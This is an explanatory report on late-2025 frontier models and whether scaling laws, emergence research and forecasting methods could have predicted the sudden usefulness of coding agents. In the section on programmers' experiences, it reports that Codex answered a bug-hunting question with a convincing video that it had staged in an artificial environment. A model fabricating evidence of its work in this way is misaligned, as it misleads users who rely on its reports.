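# Capability jumps in 2025 frontier AI models and whether scaling trends could have predicted them

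## The late-2025 models, how they were trained, and what counts as a jump

In November and December 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released new frontier models, which are among the most capable general AI systems of their time. Over the next few weeks, many programmers reported that coding agents had suddenly begun to work. A coding agent is a program in which a model writes code, runs it, reads the errors and tries again. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer with a widely read blog, described models that had become "incrementally better in a way that tips across an invisible capability line".

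Some measurements of the same models show no break at that moment. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). From September 2024 to June 2026, the highest score rose in a nearly straight line, by about 14 points a year. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the models that programmers praised most, falls below that line. We therefore need to know what changed before we can ask whether anyone could have predicted it. A gain can come from training, from the amount of computation a model spends on an answer, or from the software around the model, and users see only the result.

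### The releases of August to December 2025

| Date | Model | Developer | Days since the previous release listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | GPT-5 | OpenAI | |
| 29 September | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 53 |
| 13 November | GPT-5.1 | OpenAI | 45 |
| 18 November | Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | 5 |
| 24 November | Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 6 |
| 11 December | GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 17 |

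OpenAI released GPT‑5.1 to ChatGPT users on 12 November 2025 (OpenAI, *GPT‑5.1*, 2025) and to outside developers a day later (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT‑5.1 for developers*, 2025), so sources may give either date.

Four of the six releases came within four weeks, which makes it hard to tie a programmer's impression to one model. The lead changed hands three times in seven days, according to TechTalks' *What to know about Claude Opus 4.5* (2025), because OpenAI also released a coding model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, on 19 November. On the day Opus 4.5 was released, Willison (2025) complained in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* that new models were getting harder to evaluate. Willison did not write of an inflection point until six weeks later, in a January post that placed GPT-5.2 in November, although OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) is dated 11 December.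 By April, Willison (2026) named GPT-5.1 instead, in *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny’s Podcast*.

Newer models have since superseded all six. In August 2026 Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash, from its line of smaller and cheaper models, which scored 157 on Epoch AI's index, against 153 for GPT-5.2. OpenAI has since reached GPT-6.2, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, calls the improvement in pretraining since GPT-5.2 a huge leap.

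### Pretraining and its loss

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages in which developers make a frontier model. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of information but has not been specifically trained to follow instructions. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, regards this stage as the source of a model's intelligence and most other methods as ways of "harnessing" it.

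Pretraining loss measures how badly the base model predicts unseen text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns some probability to "chocolate". If that probability is 0.25, the token contributes −ln 0.25, or about 1.39, to the loss; if it is 0.5, the token contributes about 0.69. The loss, also known as log-perplexity, is the average over all tokens in the test text, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 0.25 would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely words each time.

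Loss depends on the test text and on how a model divides text into tokens, so losses from two laboratories are hard to compare. Within one laboratory, loss on a fixed text is very useful. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

### What a scaling law predicts

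Such forecasts rest on scaling laws. A developer trains a series of small models with increasing amounts of computation, or compute, measures the loss of each, fits a curve through the results and extends the curve to the large model it plans to build. In its basic form the curve is:

loss = floor + constant × compute^(−exponent)

The floor is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. It is above zero because many words can reasonably follow a phrase like "I really like", so nobody can predict text perfectly. The constant sets the size of the gap above the floor, and the exponent sets how quickly that gap shrinks as compute increases.

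In an invented example, the loss has a floor of 1, the current gap above it is also 1, and the exponent is 0.05. Ten times the compute multiplies the gap by 10^(−0.05), about 0.89, so the loss falls from 2.00 to 1.89. Two further tenfold increases bring it to 1.79 and then 1.71. Halving the gap would take 2^20 (about a million) times as much compute.

The formula therefore predicts a smooth decline in loss with diminishing returns, as long as the developer keeps the same recipe. Better data or a better model design changes the constant or the exponent, producing a new curve. The formula also contains no dates, so predicting the loss of next year's model requires an assumption about how fast compute will grow.

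The larger gap is between loss and ability, because loss is an average over every token in the test text, and most of those tokens have little to do with whether a model can find a bug. When OpenAI published its models' losses in November 2026, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the scale, in a comment reproduced in Don't Worry About the Vase.

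### Reasoning training and inference compute

Pretraining loss also doesn't reflect improvements made after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later model o3. The two had roughly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 for general capability and o3 scored 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning.

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. For chat assistants, the scores can come from people's preferences. In reasoning training, they come from an automatic check. For example, the model receives a broken program and a set of tests. It writes many attempted fixes, each with a long stretch of intermediate reasoning, and a computer runs the tests on every attempt. Training then shifts the model towards the reasoning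 that led to working code. Programming suits this method because tests take little compute to run, whereas no comparable check exists for the quality of an essay.

OpenAI started training its base models this way around 2023 or 2024, according to AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, and released the first product, o1-preview, in September 2024. Such models, called reasoning models, write out their intermediate steps before they answer.

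Those steps use computation every time someone runs the model. Researchers call this inference compute, as distinct from training compute, and developers can turn it up or down. GPT-5.1 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5.1, spends more time on hard questions than its predecessor did and less on easy ones. Claude Opus 4.5 has an effort setting, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* reports results at different settings on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source software. At medium effort, the model matched Claude Sonnet 4.5's best score with 76% fewer output tokens. At the highest effort, it beat that score by 4.3 percentage points with 48% fewer tokens.

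A model's score thus depends on how much computation it uses per answer. A higher score from a new model may reflect better training, more computation per answer, or both. In Anthropic's comparison, the score rose while computation per answer fell, so longer answers cannot explain the gain on that benchmark.

### Agents, harnesses and elicitation

A model on its own only produces text. To make it an agent, a developer places it in a harness, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. The harness carries out the actions the model requests and returns the results, repeating this until the task is done. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are harnesses for programming.

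Changing the harness can change what the same model achieves. When Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 on a research task, combining techniques for managing memory, tools and subordinate agents raised its score by almost 15 percentage points. On the day it released the model, Anthropic also changed Claude Code's planning mode to ask the user clarifying questions and write an editable plan before starting work. The machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Claude Code Hits Different*, felt the jump in performance only weeks after Opus 4.5 arrived, and suspected that a small product change had caused it. His guess is based on one user's experience, but it is reasonable because the model's release date alone does not explain the delay.

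Elicitation means getting a model to show abilities it already has, through better prompts, a better harness, more attempts at each problem or a little extra training. In Raschka's similar account, pretraining gives the model knowledge, later training lets it reach that knowledge, and the harness lets it apply the knowledge to a task. If this is right, an ability can go unused for months and then appear within days without showing up in the loss. Bengio and colleagues find that since January 2025 gains have come increasingly from later training and from extra compute at the time of use, neither of which the basic scaling law covers.

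Agents also need a different measure. The evaluation group METR uses a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes with a stated probability, measured by how long the task would take a person. Opus 4.5's time horizon at 50% probability was an estimated 4 hours and 50 minutes, though the model may finish such tasks much faster than a person. METR's David Rein discusses this estimate in AXRP's podcast episode *47* (2026).

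### Level shifts, slope changes and threshold crossings

People use the word "jump" for three patterns that lead to different forecasts. Suppose someone tests the best available model on the same 100 coding tasks every quarter, and the number it solves has been rising by two each quarter.

| Pattern | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | Forecast for Q10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level shift | 60 | 62 | 64 | 69 | 71 | 73 | 81 |
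| Slope change | 60 | 62 | 64 | 69 | 74 | 79 | 99 |
| Threshold crossing | 60 | 62 | 64 | 66 | 68 | 70 | 78 |

A level shift is a one-time rise above the trend, after which progress continues at the old rate. In the fourth quarter the model solves 69 tasks where the trend implied 66, then gains two a quarter as before. It stays a quarter and a half ahead of the old trend. The forecaster should keep the old rate but start from the new level.

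A slope change alters the rate of improvement, here from two tasks a quarter to five. The first four scores are the same as in a level shift, so a forecaster in the fourth quarter cannot tell which is happening. The two forecasts for the tenth quarter differ by 18 tasks.

It is unclear whether reasoning training produced a level shift or a slope change. A commenter on the LessWrong post *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* attributed a recent acceleration in time horizons to the rapid growth of reasoning training, which was catching up with pretraining in scale. The commenter argued that if the acceleration stopped soon, its lasting effect would be a level shift that brought the longer trend forward by less than a year. The curve-fitting in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) suggests a slope change as well. On three of four measures, reasoning models showed both a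 one-off rise and a rate of progress two to three times as fast. But Epoch AI connects that break with the first reasoning models, in 2024, a year before the programmers' reports.

OpenAI's pretraining loss shows a clearer change of slope. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. This change came too late to explain anything that happened in November 2025.

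The choice of scale can determine whether a series appears to contain a break. Time horizons that double at regular intervals form a straight line on a logarithmic scale and a steepening curve on a linear one. A forecaster therefore has to choose the scale before calling anything a departure from trend.

In a threshold crossing, the measured trend continues as before. Suppose that handing a task to an agent saves time only if the agent solves at least 65 tasks in 100, because below that level a programmer spends longer finding and repairing its failures than doing the work by hand. Between the third and fourth quarters, the score rises by its usual two points and crosses that threshold, and the programmer's working day changes completely. Willison's account from April fits this pattern. He found that earlier models wrote code that mostly worked but needed close attention, while the new ones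 did what they were told almost all of the time. The forecast for the score stays at 78, but forecasting the change in use also requires knowing where the threshold lies, which depends on how serious mistakes are and how easily someone can catch them.

Programmers' thresholds vary, however, so steady improvement should cross them at different times. For so many people to notice within a few weeks, either their thresholds were close together or something led them to try the new models at the same time. *November Inflection* (Fowler, 2026) suggests they did so over the Christmas break, which gave people who had been too busy with their jobs a couple of weeks to experiment.

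## Theory and small-model experiments: can smooth scaling produce sudden gains?

Researchers were arguing about whether language models gain abilities suddenly three years before programmers reported that coding agents had begun to work. The argument is relevant to threshold crossings because it concerns how steady improvement in one quantity can look like a leap in another. It also led to several methods for predicting when an ability will appear, though researchers have tested few of them on agents.

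### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. The paper gathered published results from five model families and plotted test scores against training compute. On eight tests, the models did no better than chance over a wide range of compute and then improved sharply. For example, GPT-3 scored close to zero on simple arithmetic until it reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Training a model of that size took about 2 × 10^22 arithmetic operations. Google's LaMDA needed about five times as much compute before its scores rose.

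One of the eight tests asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model could not beat chance, and its developers suggested that the network's design might be the cause. Google's PaLM later succeeded without a significant design change, using several times as much compute as any model that had failed. A forecaster who extrapolated from GPT-3's flat results would have predicted failure at any scale.

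Wei and colleagues also noted that their evidence might be flawed, because a test that gives credit only for completely correct answers can hide gradual progress. On six of the tasks, they measured the loss on the correct answer as well, and it improved among small models whose scores were still near chance. But they could not tell from this at what scale the scores would start to rise.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned this flaw into a general explanation. They argued that models improve smoothly and that researchers create the jump by choosing an all-or-nothing score. They tested the idea in three ways:

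- They had GPT-3 models of different sizes multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. The share of fully correct answers jumped with size, but the number of wrong digits fell smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest models turned out to be above chance.
- They reviewed BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Two scoring rules, exact match and multiple-choice grading, accounted for over 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers had reported there. When they rescored Google's LaMDA with a continuous measure, its jumps disappeared.
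- They produced jumps on purpose in image models. The models' errors in reconstructing pictures shrank smoothly as the models grew, but the number of pictures with an error below a chosen cutoff rose abruptly.

They did not claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities, only that the reported cases might be artefacts of measurement.

Later experiments found jumps that remained when the metric changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) uses MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and C-Eval, a similar test in Chinese, to evaluate models at many stages of training. Accuracy stayed flat until pretraining loss fell below a certain level. The probability that the models assigned to the correct answer, a continuous metric, began to improve at the same level. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the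 inner workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all of the reported jumps.

An all-or-nothing score is often the one that reflects a model's usefulness, because a programmer who asks for a working program gets little from one with a single fatal error. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes this point and adds that code generation has no obvious smoother score to replace the pass rate. It also warns that researchers may find the smooth measure only after the jump has shown them what to look for. So even if Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo are right about the cause of sudden jumps, users can still experience a real jump, and a forecaster would have needed to track the right smooth measure beforehand.

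### How small gains compound over a long task

The mathematics behind the all-or-nothing effect also applies to agents. Suppose that a task has *n* steps, that each step succeeds with probability *p*, and that a single failure ruins the task. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the task is:

success = p × p × … × p = p^n

At *p* = 0.99, an agent completes a 140-step task about 25% of the time. At *p* = 0.995, it completes the same task about 50% of the time. To find the task length that the agent completes half the time, set p^n equal to 0.5 and solve for *n*:

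n = ln 0.5 / ln p

This gives about 69 steps at 0.99 and about 138 at 0.995. When errors are rare, ln *p* is close to minus the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length. Each row of this table has half the error rate of the row above:

| Success per step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 140 steps | Length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 66% | 0.3% | 17 steps |
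| 98% | 82% | 5.9% | 34 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 24.5% | 69 steps |
| 99.5% | 95% | 49.6% | 138 steps |
| 99.75% | 98% | 70.4% | 277 steps |

If each row were a new model, someone with ten-step tasks would see progress slow down, while someone using the same models for 140-step tasks would see agents go from useless to useful within a few releases. Pretraining loss might barely change. If a step were a single token, a rise from 99% to 99.5% would lower the loss on that token by only 0.005.

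Compounding makes the curve steeper but does not create a sudden jump. The error rate would have to halve within a few weeks for success on 140-step tasks to double in that time. If it halved once a year, the same rise would take a year. Compounding can explain why a modest improvement mattered so much to people with long tasks, but not why so many of them noticed it in the same month.

Independence is a strong assumption, and Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo acknowledge that it is false even for the digits of a sum. In practice, failures cluster on hard tasks. Suppose an agent never fails on half of its tasks and succeeds with probability 0.98 per step on the other half. Its average success rate per step is still 0.99, but it completes 53% of 140-step tasks instead of 25%. Halving the error rate on the hard half raises this only to 62%, a much smaller gain than in the table. If errors instead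 become more likely as a task goes on, success falls faster with length than the formula predicts.

Self-correction changes the result even more. If an agent notices and repairs a share *r* of its errors, the chance that a step does lasting damage is (1 − p)(1 − r). An agent with *p* = 0.99 that repairs half its errors does as well as one with *p* = 0.995 that repairs none. If it repairs 90%, it completes 87% of 140-step tasks, and the length it completes half the time rises to about 693 steps, ten times the length without repair, even though it makes errors at the same rate. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues still listed recovery from basic errors in longer workflows among the weaknesses of leading systems. Reasoning training might improve this skill in particular, since it rewards code that works in the end, regardless of earlier errors.

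### Abrupt changes in small models

Researchers can also look for jumps by training small models many times, which would cost far too much with a frontier model. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) trained a 3.6-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models, to write Shakespeare one character at a time. (A phase transition is an abrupt change of state, as when water freezes.) Early in training, the output changed abruptly from random fragments to recognisable words, with nothing unusual in the loss curve. Compounding may explain part of this, because a word counts as correct only if every letter is right.

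Differences between training runs that start from different random seeds are harder to attribute to the choice of metric. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes small models that were trained to add and then tested on longer sums than those in their training. Under exact-match scoring, the results for different seeds fell into two separate clusters. The clusters remained when the researchers switched to a continuous score, the loss on whichever token the model predicted worst.

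Timing also varies with the random seed. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) uses ten seeds at each size of Pythia, a family of open models. The researchers recorded when each model first ranked the correct next token above all others. The same ability appeared at different points in training across runs, though earlier on average in larger models. The score's threshold was the same for every seed, so it cannot explain the differences between them.

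Tiny changes at the start of training can have large effects. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025) cites an experiment by Summers and Dinneen in which changing a single starting weight by about 10^−10 had the same effect as redrawing all the weights. If large models behave like the small ones, a formula based on scale can at best give the odds that a particular run will have an ability by a certain point. We don't know how far this applies to frontier models. Coding draws on many separate abilities, so random delays in learning them might largely cancel out.

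### Why a benchmark score is harder to predict than loss

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced how a predictable loss turns into an unpredictable score. They used five families of open models and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they checked how closely the models' results followed training compute as they moved from loss to accuracy:

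1. They started with the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it could write. On ARC Challenge, a benchmark of science questions, this was strongly correlated with compute (above 0.75) for about 90% of the questions.
2. They converted the logarithm into an ordinary probability. This does not change how the models rank, so the rank correlation with compute stayed the same.
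3. They divided that probability by the total for all the choices on offer. The share of questions with a strong correlation fell to about 40%.
4. They marked the model right if the correct choice had the highest probability, and wrong otherwise. This weakened the link with compute further.

Most of the predictability is lost in step 3, where the wrong answers enter the calculation. In an invented example with two choices, a small model gives the correct choice a probability of 0.02 and the wrong one 0.01, so it answers correctly. A larger model gives them 0.10 and 0.15, so it answers incorrectly, even though the probability of the correct choice has risen fivefold, as a scaling law might predict. The probabilities of correct and wrong choices both tend to rise with compute, because a better model learns which answers are plausible before it learns which one is true.

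These effects do not cancel out over a large benchmark, since a shift between two wrong answers matters only when one of them is close to overtaking the correct one. The Brier score, a continuous measure that penalises a model by the squared distance between its probabilities and the truth, was about as hard to predict as the correct answer's share of the probability in step 3. Schaeffer, an author of both this paper and the 2023 one, had earlier used the Brier score to make jumps disappear, so a smooth curve can still be hard to forecast.

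In *Small-Scale Experiments*, a review that also presents new experiments, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work in which as few as 39% of benchmark tasks scaled reliably. They also report that models with the same pretraining loss have the same capabilities if they learned from the same data, even when they differ in size or design. So the link between loss and ability can be stable without anyone knowing it in advance, and a developer who changes the data has to measure it again.

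Agents add a further difficulty because a coding agent, for example, can go wrong in countless ways at every step, whereas a multiple-choice question lists the wrong answers that matter.

### Observational scaling laws

One way around the problem is to predict performance on hard tasks from performance on easier ones instead of from loss. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected the scores of 77 public models from 21 families on standard benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and programming. They looked for a few underlying numbers that could reproduce all the scores. Three were enough to capture about 97% of the variation between models, and the first, a kind of general ability, captured nearly 80% by itself.

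Two relationships link these numbers to compute and to harder tasks:

ability = family's efficiency × log(compute) + constant

log-odds of failure on a hard task = weighted sum of abilities + constant

The log-odds of failure are the logarithm of the chance of failure divided by the chance of success. Using them produces an S-shaped curve in which success is near zero for weak models, rises steeply in the middle and levels off near 100%. With only a few models, the steep part can look like a sudden jump. Because the method gives each model family its own efficiency, it can combine models that turn compute into ability at very different rates.

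For most tests, the researchers fitted the curve to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, and predicted the results of 30 larger ones. They tried four BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had classed as emergent, two of them in arithmetic. For the arithmetic tasks, they cut the compute limit to a quarter because too many of the weaker models had already mastered them. The predictions had a much lower mean squared error than predictions from compute alone. The team published its formulas in May 2024, before some of the models existed. The formulas still held when the team checked them in September against 20 newer models, including the far larger Llama 3.1 405B.

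The paper also tested the method on agents, using AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of tasks in which a model acts over many rounds. It set aside the top 10% of models and predicted their scores from the rest. The predictions were accurate and relied heavily on the models' programming ability. However, the held-out group was only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, and only GPT-4 on AgentBoard. This evidence is encouraging but thin, and it concerns average scores over many tasks rather than the point at which a model becomes able to do a particular job.

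The method also needs the new model's scores on standard benchmarks to predict its performance on agent work. It cannot provide those scores for a model that nobody has trained, unless the developer already knows the model family's efficiency and planned compute. Scores near a benchmark's ceiling are also a problem because they can hide large gains in agent work. In the compounding table, the last halving of the error rate doubles the length of task the agent can handle but raises the ten-step score by only about two points, so a formula based on such scores would show almost no progress.

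### Predicting an ability by fine-tuning weaker models

Forecasters may want to predict an ability that no current model shows. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) looked for early signs by fine-tuning weak models, or training them a little more on the relevant task. Fine-tuned models began to beat chance at a higher pretraining loss than models that saw only a few examples in the prompt, and the ability appeared earlier when they trained on more examples.

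The team described this with two formulas. The first says that a model's score stays at a floor until its loss falls below a point *E*, then rises in a straight line:

score = floor + slope × max(E − loss, 0)

The second says how *E* depends on *D*, the number of fine-tuning examples:

E = k × (log D)^α + C

They fine-tuned weak models on different amounts of data and fitted both formulas together to find *k*, *α* and *C*. They then set *D* to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt, which gave the loss at which a model should manage the task without fine-tuning.

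For the test, they fitted the formulas to partly trained versions of OpenLLaMA 3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, and checked the predictions against versions with 7 and 13 billion. They counted a prediction as correct if it came within 0.1 nats of the true point, a nat being the unit of loss when it uses natural logarithms. Using all the 3B versions, they succeeded on all four benchmarks. They then removed the strongest versions to see how early they could have made each prediction:

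| Benchmark | What it tests | Compute needed for the ability, relative to the best model used in the fit |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Knowledge in 57 subjects | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | School maths problems | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 1.9 times |

On GSM8K, one prediction narrowly failed between two that succeeded, so the limits are approximate. Snell and colleagues contrast these modest limits with the GPT-4 report, in which OpenAI predicted scores across a thousandfold range of compute. Those predictions covered tasks where smaller models already had some success, and predicting further improvement is much easier than predicting when improvement will start.

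They also tried a harder case, the APPS programming benchmark. Llama 2 models almost always failed it, and the largest, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of the problems. The method predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody could check this without a larger Llama 2 trained on the same data, but the forecast does help us judge the method's accuracy. It puts the ability only 0.15 nats beyond the 70-billion model, yet getting there would take more than four times as many parameters, so an error of 0.1 nats would matter a great deal.

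The method may not work well for agents. Snell and colleagues note that an agent needs many skills at once, and fine-tuning on one task may not combine them. They also could not tell whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the model or brings out an ability the model already has. If the ability is already there, the method measures what better elicitation could achieve today, which would be a useful warning.

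### Tests of prediction in 2025 and 2026

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a 2025 method by Brandfonbrener and colleagues that predicts a model's loss on one set of texts from its loss on another, at up to about twenty times the training compute. This helps developers who change the training data, but the method still predicts a loss rather than a score on a task.

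Lourie and colleagues found that even forecasts of loss depend on careful tuning of the small models used to make them. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models with up to 268 million. Each training run requires settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. When they tried 4 combinations of settings at each size, no scaling law was visible. With 64, it was visible but imprecise, and it became accurate only with 256. Small models are more sensitive to these settings than large ones, so trying too few combinations can make a predictable trend look erratic.

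Another approach is to look inside the model for early signs of an ability. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tracked internal patterns that form before certain abilities appear. Across 80 training runs, the pattern typically formed 84% of the way to the step at which the ability appeared, so if it forms at step 10,000, the ability should appear at around step 11,900. Howe fixed this rule in advance and tested it on a new training configuration, where all five predictions held. Unlike a formula based on scale, this method gives a separate forecast for each run, so it can account for randomness between seeds. But it works only for abilities whose precursor is already known, and Howe limits the claim to such abilities in small models.

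The tests of these methods cover quite different kinds of task:

| Method | Tasks with checked predictions | Tested on agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Observational scaling laws (Ruan and colleagues) | Arithmetic, word puzzles, questions in Persian, school maths, agent benchmarks | Yes, with one or two held-out models per benchmark |
| Fine-tuning weaker models (Snell and colleagues) | Knowledge and common-sense questions, school maths, grammar | No; the programming forecast remains unchecked |
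| Internal precursors (Howe) | Selected abilities in small models | No |

None of these tests involved an agent working for hours on a real codebase or a model with extensive reasoning training, which can raise ability while pretraining loss stays the same. A forecaster in mid-2025 could have expected from the compounding formula that steady gains would make longer tasks feasible, but had no tested method for predicting the month when programmers would notice the change.

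## What programmers reported and what agents built

The claim that coding agents began to work in late 2025 comes mainly from programmers describing their own work. They were often specific about what had changed, but they disagreed about when, and some saw no change. Within a few months, companies and researchers had also used agents to build whole programs, which other people could inspect.

### Reports of a sudden change

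Andrej Karpathy, a former AI researcher at OpenAI and Tesla, wrote that in November he did about 80% of his coding by hand or with autocomplete and left 20% to agents. In December, agents did 80%. He called this the biggest change to his way of working in about two decades of programming, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. In a February 2026 post that Willison (2026) reproduced, he wrote that "coding agents basically didn't work before December and basically work since".

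In October 2025, Karpathy had said of agents, "They just don't work," but he was criticising agents in general, for their lack of memory and their unreliability at complex computer tasks. A month later, by his own estimate, they were already doing a fifth of his coding, so his reversal was less complete than it sounds. The move from 20% to 80% also doesn't mean that agents became four times as good, since a modest improvement can make them good enough for many more tasks at once. Even after the switch, Karpathy advised people to watch agents "like a hawk" when the code matters. He found that they build on wrong assumptions without checking them and write 1,000 lines where 100 would do.

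Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, reported on 27 December that he had merged 259 pull requests (proposed sets of changes to a project) in thirty days, or almost nine a day. He said Claude Code, running Opus 4.5, had written every line (quoted in Willison, 2025). Cherny has an interest in the product's success and knows it better than almost any customer. His other figures, 40,000 lines added and 38,000 removed, measure activity rather than value, and he gave no figures for an earlier month. He did compare the agent with the Claude of a year before, which worked for only seconds or minutes at a time, but that comparison doesn't show whether the improvement was sudden or steady.

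Comparisons over a shorter period are better evidence of a sudden change, but they point to different moments. Paul Ford, who used to run a software consultancy, wrote in a *New York Times* article excerpted by Willison that Claude Code suddenly got much better in November. LeadDev's *Why GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 are a leap forward for coding* (2026) quotes the developer Peter Steinberger, who found the step from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 "massive", which puts the change after 11 December. Max Woolf, until then a sceptic, judged Opus 4.5 and its successors to be ten times better than models released months earlier. He had tried to make them fail with projects that would have taken him months, but they kept completing the projects correctly. Adam Tornhill, whom Fowler quotes, stopped writing code by hand in late 2025 after almost forty years, without realising it at the time.

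Willison's own account has shifted. In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (Willison, 2026), published on the anniversary of Opus 4.5's release, he remembers that model as the first one reliable enough for him to use with Claude Code every day. But in October 2025, before Opus 4.5 was released, he wrote in the newsletter he publishes as simonw that he was already using agents for large pieces of work on his main projects. Under his supervision, Claude Code had written most of the code for a redesign of the permissions system in his software Datasette, in over 100 commits (saved changes). Both accounts can be true if he had to correct the agent constantly in October and much less in December. That would mean agents became more reliable at work they could already do.

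These writers also read and quote one another. Fowler's post on the November inflection quotes Willison, and LeadDev interviewed Willison. When Willison linked to Woolf's article in February, he introduced it as another in the genre of "OK, coding agents got good in November" posts. By then, a programmer whose results had been improving since the summer could have taken the November date from other posts, so ten such posts are weaker evidence than ten independent observations.

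### Programmers who saw little change

Other programmers tried the same models and saw no jump. One tried to build a note-taking app from scratch with Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and reported in an online discussion that almost nothing had changed since August. This programmer worked out a detailed specification, an architecture and a step-by-step plan, and also tried describing only the features a user would see. Either way, the agent needed constant guidance to add a feature, and the tests it wrote were not enough to catch its bugs.

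In reply, a programmer with a codebase of a million lines described Opus 4.5 as a vast improvement, and said it was now worthwhile to use agents for 80% to 90% of changes to that code, which it had not been with earlier models. The programmer's standard task for trying out models was to convert about 2,000 lines of tests from an old testing framework to a new one. Opus 4.5 managed it after some early corrections, with fewer bugs than Sonnet 4.5 and in a third of the time. This is only one task, but unlike most of the testimony, it compares two models on the same work.

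In their experiences, the new project failed and the old codebase benefited, contrary to a common view of where agents are useful. Lambert, in Interconnects, found agents much easier to use on new projects than in production code. The blogger addyo, in *The 80% Problem in Agentic Coding*, likewise suspected that Karpathy's shift might apply more to new or personal projects than to older software. How precisely the task is specified may matter more than the age of the code. Existing tests define exactly what the converted version must do, whereas an app designed around one person's tastes leaves the agent to guess.

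People also judge agents by different standards. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu looked into why some programmers rave about the tests that models write while others find them close to worthless. The enthusiasts had done almost no testing before, so even poor tests were a big gain for them. In mid-2025, Luu, who uses agents heavily, asked Codex which change had introduced a bug. Codex named one and produced a convincing video of the bug appearing after it. A less suspicious user would have counted this as a success, but Luu tried to reproduce the bug by hand and found that Codex had staged the video in an artificial environment.

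Nobody knows how common each experience was. The programmer with the note-taking app suspected that people with poor results blamed their own skills and kept quiet. Woolf, by contrast, felt pressure not to praise the new models in public, because anyone who did sounded like a promoter.

The kind of program matters too. In May 2026, a commenter on *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* asked how much of the inflection point was marketing, since the latest models still struggled to make a game. Five months later, Willison (2026) announced a new inflection point for games, and by November he was counting three in a year. Steady improvement would produce the same series of announcements if it crossed the threshold for one kind of work after another.

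### Why the excitement came weeks after the release

Anthropic released Opus 4.5 on 24 November, but much of the excitement came in late December and January. Even Lambert, who was using coding agents regularly, didn't feel the jump until weeks after the release.

The Christmas break that Fowler pointed to explains part of the delay. Willison recalls that he and many others spent it tinkering with the new tools and were ready to use them for real work by January. The break may have affected when people noticed the improvement, but it could not have caused it. Willison told LeadDev that the models themselves had changed and credited reinforcement learning on code.

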